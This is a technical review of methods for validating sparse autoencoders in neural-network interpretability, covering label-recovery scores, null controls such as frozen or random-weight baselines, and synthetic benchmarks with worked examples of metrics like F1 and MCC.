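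Both SAEs get a perfect score on a many-to-one test, which counts a group of latents as firing when any member fires. The five parts together cover the whole concept, and the "snake" latent fills the gap in "starts with S" without adding false positives, since "snake" always starts with S. This test is fair for checking whether the SAE contains the concept in some form. But it can't show whether an analyst would recognise the concept from any one latent, so it makes sense to report both scores.

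### Matching groups and then changing the input

The most thorough recent method comes from Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They worked with two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and two collections of photographs. One has labels for 312 attributes of birds, such as the shape of the bill, and the other for 80 kinds of everyday object. They build a group of latents for each attribute as follows:

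1. Choose the latent whose firings best match the images that have the attribute.
2. Cross off the images it covers, and choose the latent that best matches the ones that remain.
3. Stop after three latents, or earlier if another would not raise the F1 of the group.

For the choice in the first two steps, they recommend a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

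If one latent has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.5, and another has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9, the second has the higher F1 (0.72 against 0.66), but the first has the higher F0.5 (0.81 against 0.64). The first is the better start for a group, because latents added later can catch the images it misses but cannot remove its false alarms.

A large dictionary is more likely to match a label by chance, so Klotz and colleagues also subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. After this correction, groups of latents still matched the labels better than single latents did. Every SAE scored well below classifiers trained on the same labels.

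A match can still arise only because certain things tend to appear together in photographs. To check for this, the researchers used an image generator to alter one attribute at a time, such as changing a bird's plain breast to a striped one or removing an umbrella from a street scene. Discarding failed edits left 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. If the matches are right, changing plain to striped should switch the "striped" latents on and the "plain" latents off. In 100 such pairs, the "striped" group might switch on in 60 and off in 5, a net change of +0.55. The "plain" group might switch off in 50 and on in 10, a net change of −0.40. The response score is the first net change minus the second, which is 0.95 out of a possible 2. The maximum is 1 for the scenes, because those edits only remove objects.

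Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less well to the altered images. This was clearest when the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of latents per image, was applied to CLIP's representations of birds. Its match with the labels improved up to a dictionary size of 2,048 latents, while its response score peaked early and then fell sharply. The two scores diverged similarly for three of the four designs on everyday scenes.

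The pattern was not universal. For two designs on the bird images, the scores rose and fell together, and the declines were generally milder with DINOv2. In one case the response score improved with dictionary size. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but their more important result for validation is that the two scores can disagree. Across all their SAEs for everyday scenes with CLIP, the correlation between the group-matching score and the response score was close to zero.

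One of their examples suggests why. The latent that best matched "sports ball" responded most strongly to four tennis photographs, only two of which clearly showed a ball. If most tennis photographs in a collection contain a ball, a latent that responds to tennis will match the label fairly well. But it can keep firing when the ball is removed, because the photograph still shows tennis. Having more latents makes it more likely that one will match a label in this way.

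Latents for attributes that the generator was not supposed to alter still changed in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes, which Klotz and colleagues regard as low. Faulty edits may explain some of these changes, since a blind recheck rejected about one in ten of the bird pairs that their automatic filter had passed.

### Good latents with bad scores

The "sports ball" latent fits its label poorly, but it may represent tennis very well. Label-recovery tests underrate real features whenever their boundaries differ from the label's.

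If 1,000 words contain the letter L and 200 of them have a capital L, a latent that fires on exactly those 200 detects "capital L" perfectly. Scored against the label "letter L", the same latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33. Matching groups of latents to the label would help here if another latent fires on the lower-case words.

Combining latents with "or" doesn't help when a latent is broader than the label, because adding latents can only make the group fire more often. For the label "orange upperparts", Klotz and colleagues found latents that fired on orange birds regardless of where the orange was. They mention that an SAE might represent "striped belly" with one latent for stripes and another for bellies. Detecting a striped belly would then require both to fire, and their procedure doesn't look for such combinations.

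Wrong labels cause similar losses. One of the best examples for "striped breast" showed a striped bird that an annotator had marked as not striped. Other failures are genuine, and you can usually distinguish them from labelling errors by looking at the images. For example, "purple underparts" occurs in very few photographs, and none of the four images that most strongly activated the matched latents showed it.

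When a score is low, the tester should look at the examples. If the images or texts that activate a latent clearly have something in common, the label may be wrong. Inspecting a few dozen of the worst matches takes an afternoon and can reveal concepts missing from the list.

### A dictionary built from the labels

Testing what people can do with the latents is one way to avoid arguing over a concept's boundaries. Makelov and colleagues did this for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three properties that the model uses: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two names comes first.

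Makelov and colleagues used these properties to build a supervised dictionary as a yardstick. The direction for "the answer is Mary" is simply the average activation over sentences where the answer is Mary, minus the average over all sentences:

u(Mary) = average(a, given that the answer is Mary) − average(a)

They approximate any activation as the overall average plus one direction for each of the three properties. To change the answer from Mary to John, they subtract u(Mary) and add u(John). The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next word as when they insert the activation from a sentence that has John in that place.

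An SAE has no latent labelled "Mary", and it may divide the information differently from the labels. To make the comparison fair, Makelov and colleagues used an algorithm to find the two changes among the active latents that brought the activation closest to the target, such as removing one latent and adding another. They also measured how much of the original activation each edit replaced, because an SAE with one latent for every whole sentence could otherwise succeed by replacing the entire activation.

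The original ReLU design did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary, but newer designs came close. This is good evidence that an SAE can separate properties without using the same directions as the researchers, but weaker evidence that it can discover unknown ones. The successful SAEs were trained only on sentences of this one form, and in the best design the researchers set the number of active latents to three to match the three properties. ReLU SAEs trained on general web text did worse still. Makelov and colleagues also call it a central limitation that they imposed the properties themselves.

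### Losing to simpler methods

Two large comparisons in 2025 damaged the reputation of SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they trained one classifier on the activations of the model Gemma-2-9B and another on the latents of an SAE for the same model. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets but, according to Shi and colleagues, did worse on average in every condition, including when training examples were few, one answer was rare or some labels were wrong. Adding them to a set of other classifiers did not consistently improve the results.

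Wu and colleagues' benchmark AxBench used 500 concepts and the smaller model Gemma-2-2B. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than the SAE, including a standard classifier and asking a language model whether the text contained the concept. AxBench also tested steering, which means making a model include a concept in its answers. For example, the model had to answer "where should I visit today?" fluently and relevantly while mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Asking the model to do this and fine-tuning it on suitable answers both worked better than increasing the value of the matching latent. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

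Peng and colleagues point out that the detection results are not very surprising. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a classifier that uses the SAE starts at a disadvantage. A second disadvantage is that the SAE learned its latents before anyone supplied a label, whereas an ordinary classifier can learn exactly the direction that separates basketball players from other people.

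### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

Their main reply is that these comparisons supply the concept that a discovery tool is supposed to find. The question "Does this text mention dogs?" already names the concept, but to answer "What predicts engagement with a headline?" a researcher has to find the relevant concepts first. One can't train a classifier for a concept that nobody has thought of yet.

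Research at Anthropic used a tool closely related to SAEs to study how a model writes rhymes. After the model wrote a line ending in "grab it", but before it started the next line, units for "words rhyming with 'it'" and for "rabbit" were active. The next line ended in "rabbit". Changing those units confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. A researcher could have tested for "rabbit" with a classifier, but only if they had already thought to look for that concept.

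The distinction explains how a discovery tool can do worse than a trained classifier at detection and still be useful. For example, a latent that fires on only 300 of 1,000 surprising headlines detects surprise poorly, but an analyst who reads 20 of those 300 may still see what they have in common.

But it doesn't follow that SAEs discover unknown concepts well. Peng and colleagues divided published results into known and unknown concepts after the results were in, and the same results also fit the explanation that SAEs win only where they have few strong rivals. Even if SAEs are the best available tool for listing unknown concepts, they may still miss most of them, as did the tool that found 9.5% of the unnamed features. The direct evidence that Peng and colleagues cite is that SAEs suggested more useful hypotheses than rival methods did, which shows how good their finds were but not how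 many concepts they missed.

Some failures on known concepts also matter for discovery. If a simple classifier can detect a common concept almost perfectly and no latent comes close to it, the SAE would probably have missed that concept if it had been unknown. An average score doesn't show how many concepts were missed in this way. A coverage of 0.48 could mean that 48% of the properties have a perfect latent and the rest have none, or that every property has a latent with an F1 of 0.48. An analyst would miss about half of the properties in the first case but might recognise nearly all of them in the second. Testers who care about discovery should count the concepts without any usable latent and give less weight to small differences in F1.

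Peng and colleagues also discuss the objection that the most important tasks concern known concepts. A company that wants to stop its model from flattering users, or from helping someone make a weapon, knows what it is looking for. The negative results apply directly to such tasks, and SAEs would need to beat the simpler methods to be worth using. Peng and colleagues respond by listing questions where the concept is not known in advance, such as which features of an application influence a hiring model, or which symptoms in medical notes predict how a patient will fare.

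Both sides have a point, and many projects involve both finding unknown concepts and detecting known ones. An auditor may use an SAE to discover that a hiring model reacts to gaps in employment, then train a classifier to detect those gaps reliably.

### What to report

A reader can't interpret a label-recovery score without knowing where the labels came from. The tests above differ a good deal in this respect:

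| Test | Who chose the concepts | How common they are | Possible tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench probing | The benchmark's authors, from existing datasets | At least 20% of texts | The authors offer the benchmark for adjusting SAEs, so later scores may be too high |
| Chess boards | The rules of the game, plus a strategy list by the authors | At most 4% of positions on average for piece positions | The authors presented a new training method in the same paper |
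| Bird attributes | The makers of the photograph collection | About 10% of images on average | The authors set the group size after seeing results on these collections |
| GPT-2 sentences | The authors, from earlier research on the model | Set by the sentence template | The best SAE had as many active latents as there were properties |

A chess board holds at most 32 pieces, so at most 32 of the 768 properties are true at once, and the average property is true in at most about 4% of positions. Averages like this can hide very rare concepts, so a report should give each concept's frequency next to its score. It should also give the score of a supervised classifier, which shows whether the concept was there to find, and state whether one latent or a group of latents had to match the concept.

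Ideally, the people who choose the concepts should not be the ones who built the tool. A designer who expects an SAE to be good at topics and bad at tone may unintentionally fill the list with topics. Karvonen and colleagues say their board-game scores are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions", even though most of the properties they used came from the rules of chess.

Tuning can inflate a tool's score, and this is easy to overlook. Testers usually hold back some texts, but a designer who has tried 50 settings and kept the one that best recovers 100 concepts has fitted the tool to those concepts, and testing on new texts won't reveal this. It is better to hold back concepts as well. The designer could tune on 50 of them while somebody else keeps the other 50 secret until the settings are final. If the tool recovers 90% of the first set and 65% of the second, 65% is the figure to publish.

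## Comparing the tool with one that has learned nothing

A recovery score is hard to interpret without knowing what a tool that has learned nothing would score. In a null control, the tester applies the same scoring procedure to a version of the tool or data from which nothing real can be discovered, then compares the two results.

Even an established test can accept an answer that contains no information. Physicists who simplify a complicated system usually require that the current values of the simplified variables predict their future values. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) applied this requirement to a "simplification" that replaces every state of the system with zero. This simplification passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, because a constant is easy to predict. Trying this one uninformative candidate revealed a flaw in the test that more data would not have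 revealed.

### The best of 65,536 latents

Label-recovery tests usually report the best match among many latents, and the best of many chance matches can look impressive. Suppose 65,536 latents have nothing to do with a label, and a tester computes each one's correlation with the label over n texts. Most of these correlations will be close to zero, but the largest of N will be roughly

r_max ≈ √(2 ln N / n)

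For 65,536 latents, the formula gives about 0.33 with 200 texts and 0.15 with 1,000, slightly above the typical maximum. The number of texts matters much more than the size of the dictionary. Starting from 200 texts, doubling the dictionary raises the value only to 0.34, while quadrupling the number of texts halves it.

A latent can match a concept far better by chance when the concept is rare. Suppose a concept occurs in 2 of 200 texts, and each latent fires on two texts at random. Each latent has one chance in 19,900 of firing on exactly the right two, so about three of the 65,536 latents will match the concept perfectly. A tester therefore needs enough texts that have the concept, not just a large collection.

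The remedy is to choose the latent on one set of texts and score it on another. If the best unrelated latent has a correlation of 0.33 on the first 200 texts, its expected correlation on 200 new ones is zero, and the measured value will usually fall between −0.14 and 0.14. A latent with a true correlation of 0.5 will still score about 0.5. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) ranks latents on one set of data and scores them again on an independent set. The second set no longer protects against chance matches if the tester searches it too, because the best of 100 unrelated candidates would reach about 0.2 on it by chance.

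Shuffling the labels measures the inflation directly. The tester reassigns the labels to texts at random, searches all the latents again for the best match, and repeats this a few hundred times. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) looked for the latent whose average value differed most between two groups of prompts. The largest difference was 31.55 with the real labels. Over 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. The comparison was fair because each shuffle's figure was also the maximum across all the latents, whereas a typical latent's difference would not include the inflation from searching.

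Anyone who wants a list of finds has to limit the share that are false. Testing 65,536 latents unrelated to the label at the usual 5% level would produce about 3,300 false finds. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes knockoffs, artificial counterparts that mimic the correlations among the real latents but have no link of their own to the label. If 100 latents score clearly higher than their counterparts and 10 counterparts score clearly higher than their latents, about 10 of the 100 are probably false.

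### What each control removes

Held-out texts and shuffled labels help rule out matches caused by accidents of sampling, but they can't show that a match results from training. A latent with random weights still computes something from the text, and if its output happens to correlate with the label, it will do so on new texts too. Testing whether training matters requires other controls that remove the learning itself.

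| Control | What it removes | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Any link between texts and labels | The latents and the search through them |
| Untrained SAE | Everything the SAE learned | The network's real activations |
| SAE with frozen random parts | What the frozen part would have learned | What the rest of the SAE learns |
| Trained SAE on a random network | Everything the network learned | Patterns in the texts, and SAE training |

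The right baseline depends on the claim. To show that SAE training found a concept, researchers need to compare the SAE with an untrained or partly frozen one on the same activations, whereas showing that the network learned the concept requires a comparison with a network that has learned nothing. But a social scientist who uses an SAE only to explore documents may not mind if a concept also turns up in a random network, because it can still be a real property of the documents.

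A control should also have the same advantages as the real tool, including the same number of latents to search. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of equal size. When a test changes latents instead of just reading them, the natural control is to change other latents of the same SAE. The neutrino study picks latents that fire about as often as the ones being tested. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model*, which examines a model that forecasts stock-market volatility, uses matched random latents.

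### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions, alongside a separate test on synthetic data:

- In the frozen decoder, the arrows are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, each latent reads a fixed random direction of the activations. Only the decoder learns.
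- In the soft-frozen decoder, training may turn the random arrows, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.) The encoder learns freely.

They trained all of these on activations from the language models Gemma-2-2B (layers 12 and 19) and Llama-3-8B (layer 16), using two recent SAE designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU.

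The interpretability test had a language model describe each of 200 random latents, then use the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate that latent. Half of the texts activated it, so guessing scores 0.5. The probing test came from SAEBench and used one latent per concept. The editing test replaced some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French. The score averages success at changing the one fact and success at preserving the others.

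The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures come from two different baselines. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 in interpretability (0.88 in the main text) and 0.73 in editing, while the 0.69 in probing belongs to the frozen decoder. The fuller results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma show that no baseline kept up on everything:

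| | Trained SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The probing result is the most damaging for current practice. The frozen encoder's latents read random directions, yet the best latent for each concept achieved more than half of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues explain that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will inevitably correlate with a concept by chance. SAEBench scores its classifiers on new texts, so these correlations hold beyond the original sample.

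The interpretability result is weaker evidence because whether a description fits depends on when a latent fires. The encoder determines this, and the soft-frozen version's encoder learned without restriction. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

Most of the editing comparisons provide little evidence. An edit that does nothing fails to make the model place Paris in Japan but preserves every other fact, so it should score about 0.5. One frozen SAE for Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. The trained SAEs for Llama and for layer 19 of Gemma scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a baseline could match them while hardly editing anything successfully. At layer 12 the trained SAE did succeed, and both fully frozen versions did clearly worse.

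Korznikov and colleagues ran each version three times. Across the models and designs, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs per version, the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons doesn't show that the scores are equal.

Testing single latents may be unfair to SAEs because they represent concepts with groups of latents. Korznikov and colleagues respond that the baselines also remained competitive with five latents. But the trained SAE's lead over the best baseline in the table grows from 0.03 with one latent to 0.05 with five, which suggests that training adds something the one-latent test misses.

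### How much the soft-frozen decoder can learn

Two of the three headline figures come from the soft-frozen decoder, so it matters whether this version has learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it can hardly have learned the true features. They calculate that the chance of any random arrow starting close enough to reach a given feature's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They also found that one ordinary SAE had reached most of its final reconstruction quality after 5% of training, when most of its arrows had barely turned.

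However, an arrow can carry a good deal of information about a feature without pointing exactly along it. At the limit of what the rule permits, the final arrow is

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where r is the random start and u is any direction at right angles to it. Both have length one, and so does d, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can choose u freely. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, so almost any feature is nearly at right angles to r, and training can give the arrow a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. Among 73,728 purely random arrows, the best match would reach only about 0.1. The soft-frozen decoder therefore has plenty of room to learn.

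Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The table adds their fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start:

| Minimum cosine with start | Largest new component | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

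They take the fairly stable probing and editing scores between 0.80 and 0.95 as evidence that these tests don't require learned directions. The last row supports this for probing but not for editing, where the score falls sharply once the directions cannot move at all. Even the frozen decoder that scored 0.69 in probing used some information from the data, since its random directions were drawn to match the overall spread of real activations.

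*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concludes in the abstract of its November 2026 version that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". Its conference abstract claims only that current metrics cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The experiment on real activations supports the conference abstract's claim much better than the later one.

### SAEs on networks with random weights

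Frozen SAEs test what the tool's training contributes. To test what the network's training contributes, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained ordinary SAEs on random versions of Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions had the weights from before training began. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for words or word fragments. As a control, they also fed the trained network fresh random noise in place of every word's vector.

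For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents and then used the descriptions to judge which marked words had really activated the latents. SAEs on random networks often scored about as well as SAEs on the trained one, especially for larger models. With noise as input, scores were close to chance. The crucial difference from noise is that a random network still receives the same vector each time a word appears.

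However, latents in later layers of the trained network responded to a wider range of words, while those in random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few, such as "trainers" or "papers". The language model's descriptions sometimes obscured this difference. One latent from a random network fired on "Stark" in the names of a town, a company and a film character, but the model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

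Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not show that an SAE has found features the network learned to compute. They say explicitly that they are not claiming SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. Critics in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* largely accepted the data but blamed the scoring method, because single-word latents are the easiest to describe. They also pointed out that Anthropic had run a similar control in 2023 on a one-layer model. Its researchers found many single-word latents and could not make much sense of the others.

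The critics are probably right about the cause, but their explanation is also a good reason not to rely on the score. If a latent for the word "papers" passes a test as easily as a latent for an abstract idea, passing doesn't show that the tool finds abstract ideas. Other tests do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues note that in the chess study by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in the trained networks.

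### Patterns that were already in the input

A random network can pass on patterns that it never learned. If its input is a sum of features, z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, then multiplying by any table of weights W gives

z₁(Wa₁) + z₂(Wa₂) + …

The arrows change but the strengths z stay the same, so an SAE may still find the same features in the output. Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplication. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may even make data easier to describe with a few latents, but they do not determine which effect explains their main result.

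A latent can match a labelled concept that the network has not learned. Suppose a fifth of the texts are about tennis, and the word "tennis" appears in 60% of those and 1% of the others. A latent that fires on this word has a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.60, so its F1 is 0.73, even in a random network. The match will also hold on new texts, because the word and the topic occur together there too.

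Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PhysSAE*, had to deal with this problem in networks trained to solve equations from physics. They looked for latents that follow quantities such as the steepness of a shock wave. Shuffling was too weak a control. The latents and the physical quantities both vary smoothly over space and time, while shuffled values jump around, so every concept passed easily. (The same can happen with text, where neighbouring words share a topic, so it is safer to shuffle labels between whole documents than between words.)

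One study repeated the whole procedure on untrained networks and on networks trained to solve other equations. A concept passed if the real network's score exceeded the 95th percentile of the scores from these comparison networks. With the best single latent, 13 of 25 concepts passed, compared with about one expected by chance.

A network can fail this test even if it has learned the concept, and can pass without having learned its task. One network solved the heat equation with an error of 0.1% but failed on all three concepts, because untrained networks represent such smooth shapes just as well. Another passed on all four concepts, although it had failed to solve the equation for a fast-moving wave, with an error of 98%.

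The control was most informative for the individual terms that a network has to balance to solve its equation. Patil and colleagues recorded their predictions before training networks on three new equations. For one equation, a linear readout explained 99% of the variation in the diffusion term, compared with 15% at the 95th percentile of the null networks.

### Finds that beat the control and still fail

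*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also tested SAEs for Pythia models. It linked each latent to the next word most over-represented where the latent fired, and accepted the link if that word was more than four times as common there as elsewhere in the data. This rule rejected all 16 null latents, which included random directions and scrambled copies of real latents.

The study then removed strongly linked latents from the network one at a time and checked whether this worsened predictions of the linked word more than other predictions. It did for 45% of the latents the study could evaluate, compared with 0.5% of control latents with similar activity. The links were therefore informative, but more than half of them got no support from this second test. Some of those may still be correct, since a network can sometimes compensate for a missing latent.

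The null latents were also easy to reject, because even the noisy copies of real latents had lost most of their link to a word. A tester should include harder cases. For example, one could check whether a latent for another sport that fires about as often as a "tennis" latent would pass the same test.

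## Testing on synthetic data whose features are known

Null controls can expose a test that is too easy, but they can't show how many real features a tool missed. For that, a tester needs a complete list of the features, and the simplest way to get one is to generate the data. The tester creates artificial activations from chosen features, trains the tool on the activations alone, and compares the tool's latents with the list. Genomics researchers use simulated cells in the same way.

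### How to make artificial activations

Most synthetic tests of SAEs follow the same steps:

1. Draw a direction for each feature, usually a random arrow of length one. In a space with many dimensions, random arrows are nearly at right angles, even if there are more arrows than dimensions.
2. Decide which features fire, giving each its own probability.
3. Draw a strength for each feature that fires.
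4. Multiply each of these features' arrows by its strength and add up the results.

The sum is the artificial activation. It has the form that the linear representation hypothesis assumes, sometimes with a constant offset added.

Suppose three features in two dimensions have the arrows (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). If the first two fire with strengths 4 and 5, the activation is 4 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7, 4). The SAE receives only this result. The first and third features, with strengths 7 and 4, would produce the same activation, so no tool could determine from it alone which pair fired. The SAE has to work out the arrows from many activations, while the tester knows them from the start.

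Step 2 can include relations between features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw a number from a bell curve for each feature, and the feature fires if the number exceeds a cutoff. For a feature that should fire 2% of the time, the cutoff is 2.05. Two such features fire together in 0.04% of activations if their numbers are independent, but in about 0.34% if they have a correlation of 0.5. To create a hierarchy, the program switches off "golden retriever" whenever "dog" is off.

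These tests grew out of *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage and colleagues supplied the features and a small network learned the directions representing them. Later in 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge of the AI company Conjecture chose the directions themselves and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find them. They used twice as many features as dimensions, with unequal frequencies and some correlation between features. The SAEs recovered almost all the features across a nearly tenfold range of sparsity penalties. Dictionaries up to eight times larger than the true one also worked. When the penalty was too weak, an SAE could reconstruct the data well but still recover the features poorly.

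Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench because experiments like this were too small and too varied to compare SAE designs. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 features fire at once. Each feature fires on between 0.05% and 40% of activations. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, where each parent has four children and only one child can fire at a time.

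### Matching latents to features

After training, the tester has one list of true arrows and another of the SAE's arrows, and needs to pair them up. The standard score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which, despite its name, is an average of cosine similarities. Suppose three latents have these similarities to three features:

| | Tennis | Football | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
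| Latent 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Latent 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Each latent must be paired with a different feature, so there are six possible pairings. If latent 1 is paired with tennis, its closest feature, the best remaining arrangement pairs latent 2 with football and latent 3 with weather, for an average of (0.72 + 0.10 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.57. If latent 1 is paired with football and latent 2 with tennis, the average is (0.68 + 0.30 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.63. No other pairing has a higher average, so the MCC is 0.63. For large tables, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all.

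Conjecture's researchers, and later Korznikov and colleagues, used a more lenient score. It averages each feature's similarity to its closest latent, and the same latent can count for more than one feature. Here latent 1, a mixture of tennis and football, counts for both, so the score is (0.72 + 0.68 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.77. One-to-one matching is better for checking whether separate features have separate latents.

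An MCC can hide complete misses, as average coverage can in the board-game tests, so it helps to count how many features have a latent that matches them above a fixed threshold, such as 0.8. The MCC also averages only over matched pairs, so when there are fewer latents than features, it leaves out the unmatched features. An SAE with 4,096 perfect latents would have an MCC of 1.0 on SynthSAEBench but a completeness of only 25%.

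The MCC compares the directions of latents and features, but not when they fire. To compare firing, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent with its closest feature and compute an F1 score from when the two fire.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

Besides testing frozen SAEs on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues ran an experiment with 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions. The features fired independently, about 20 at a time. The researchers trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so both settings were right from the start.

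In one version of the data, all features were equally frequent. The TopK design, which keeps exactly 20 latents for every input, recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs let the number vary between inputs. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and the Matryoshka SAE uses nested dictionaries. These three explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's hard limit reduced the alternative solutions that training could settle on.

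In the other version, the most common features fired once in 16 activations and the rarest once in about 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The Matryoshka SAE found a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent ones.

The uneven frequencies partly explain how an SAE could miss so much and still reconstruct well. With this distribution, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% for almost 99%, so rare features hardly affect the average error.

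But that can't explain the results with equal frequencies, which probably arise because the dictionary is so large for the space. Among 3,200 random arrows in 100 dimensions, the closest one to any given target has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the part of the target along that arrow removes 0.35², or 12%, of its squared length. Repeating this on what remains, for 20 steps in total, leaves roughly 0.88²⁰, or 8%. Arrows unrelated to the true features could therefore reconstruct more than 90% of the data. SAEs usually choose all their latents at once, which works less well, but the example shows that a good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features.

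If a label-recovery test on the uneven data covered just the 160 most frequent features, a tool that found only the most frequent 8% of all features would get the same perfect score as one that found the most frequent 43%.

### Why two synthetic tests disagree

Results on SynthSAEBench look much better. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88 at their peak, compared with 0.97 for supervised classifiers trained on the 4,096 most frequent features. Several differences help explain the gap between this and a recovery rate of 7–9%:

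| | Korznikov and colleagues | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 3,200 in 100 dimensions | 16,384 in 768 dimensions |
| Active at once | About 20 | About 34 |
| Rarest feature | 1 in 316,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Relations between features | None | Family trees and weak correlations |
| Latents | 3,200 | 4,096 |
| Score | Share of all features that have a close latent | Average F1 over latents |

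The 7–9% is a measure of completeness, while the 0.88 describes the latents the tool produced and is therefore closer to reliability.

The smaller data set is also more crowded. Reading a feature's strength along its arrow also picks up interference from the other active features. This interference is typically about 45% as large as the feature's own strength in Korznikov and colleagues' data (√20 / √100), but 21% in SynthSAEBench (√34 / √768). In the smaller data set, dozens of absent features would give as high a reading as an active one, which would hardly ever happen in SynthSAEBench. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder. Adding correlations may make the task harder, but using more dimensions could make it considerably easier.

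The two teams also ranked the designs differently on the same data. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, TopK recovered features best and Matryoshka worst, with either 20 or 100 active latents. With 100, the average cosine between a feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK. They also adapted training to their benchmark, including adding a new loss term to revive Matryoshka latents that had stopped firing. Korznikov and colleagues instead reused the settings from their own experiment, so the rankings may partly reflect how well each team tuned each design.

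Korznikov and colleagues dismiss TopK's good results on their own synthetic data as an artefact of the simple set-up, because on real activations frozen versions of TopK remained competitive with the trained one, as with other designs. This argument is weak because they also argue that scores on real activations can't establish that an SAE has found the true features. If so, those scores can't establish that TopK failed to find them either.

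Matching Pursuit SAEs pick latents one at a time, always taking the one whose direction is closest to what is left to reconstruct. They had the best reconstruction on SynthSAEBench but recovered the known features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, reconstruction got worse for the other designs but improved for Matching Pursuit, even as its MCC and F1 fell. This happened because the crowding gave it more wrong directions that happened to fit.

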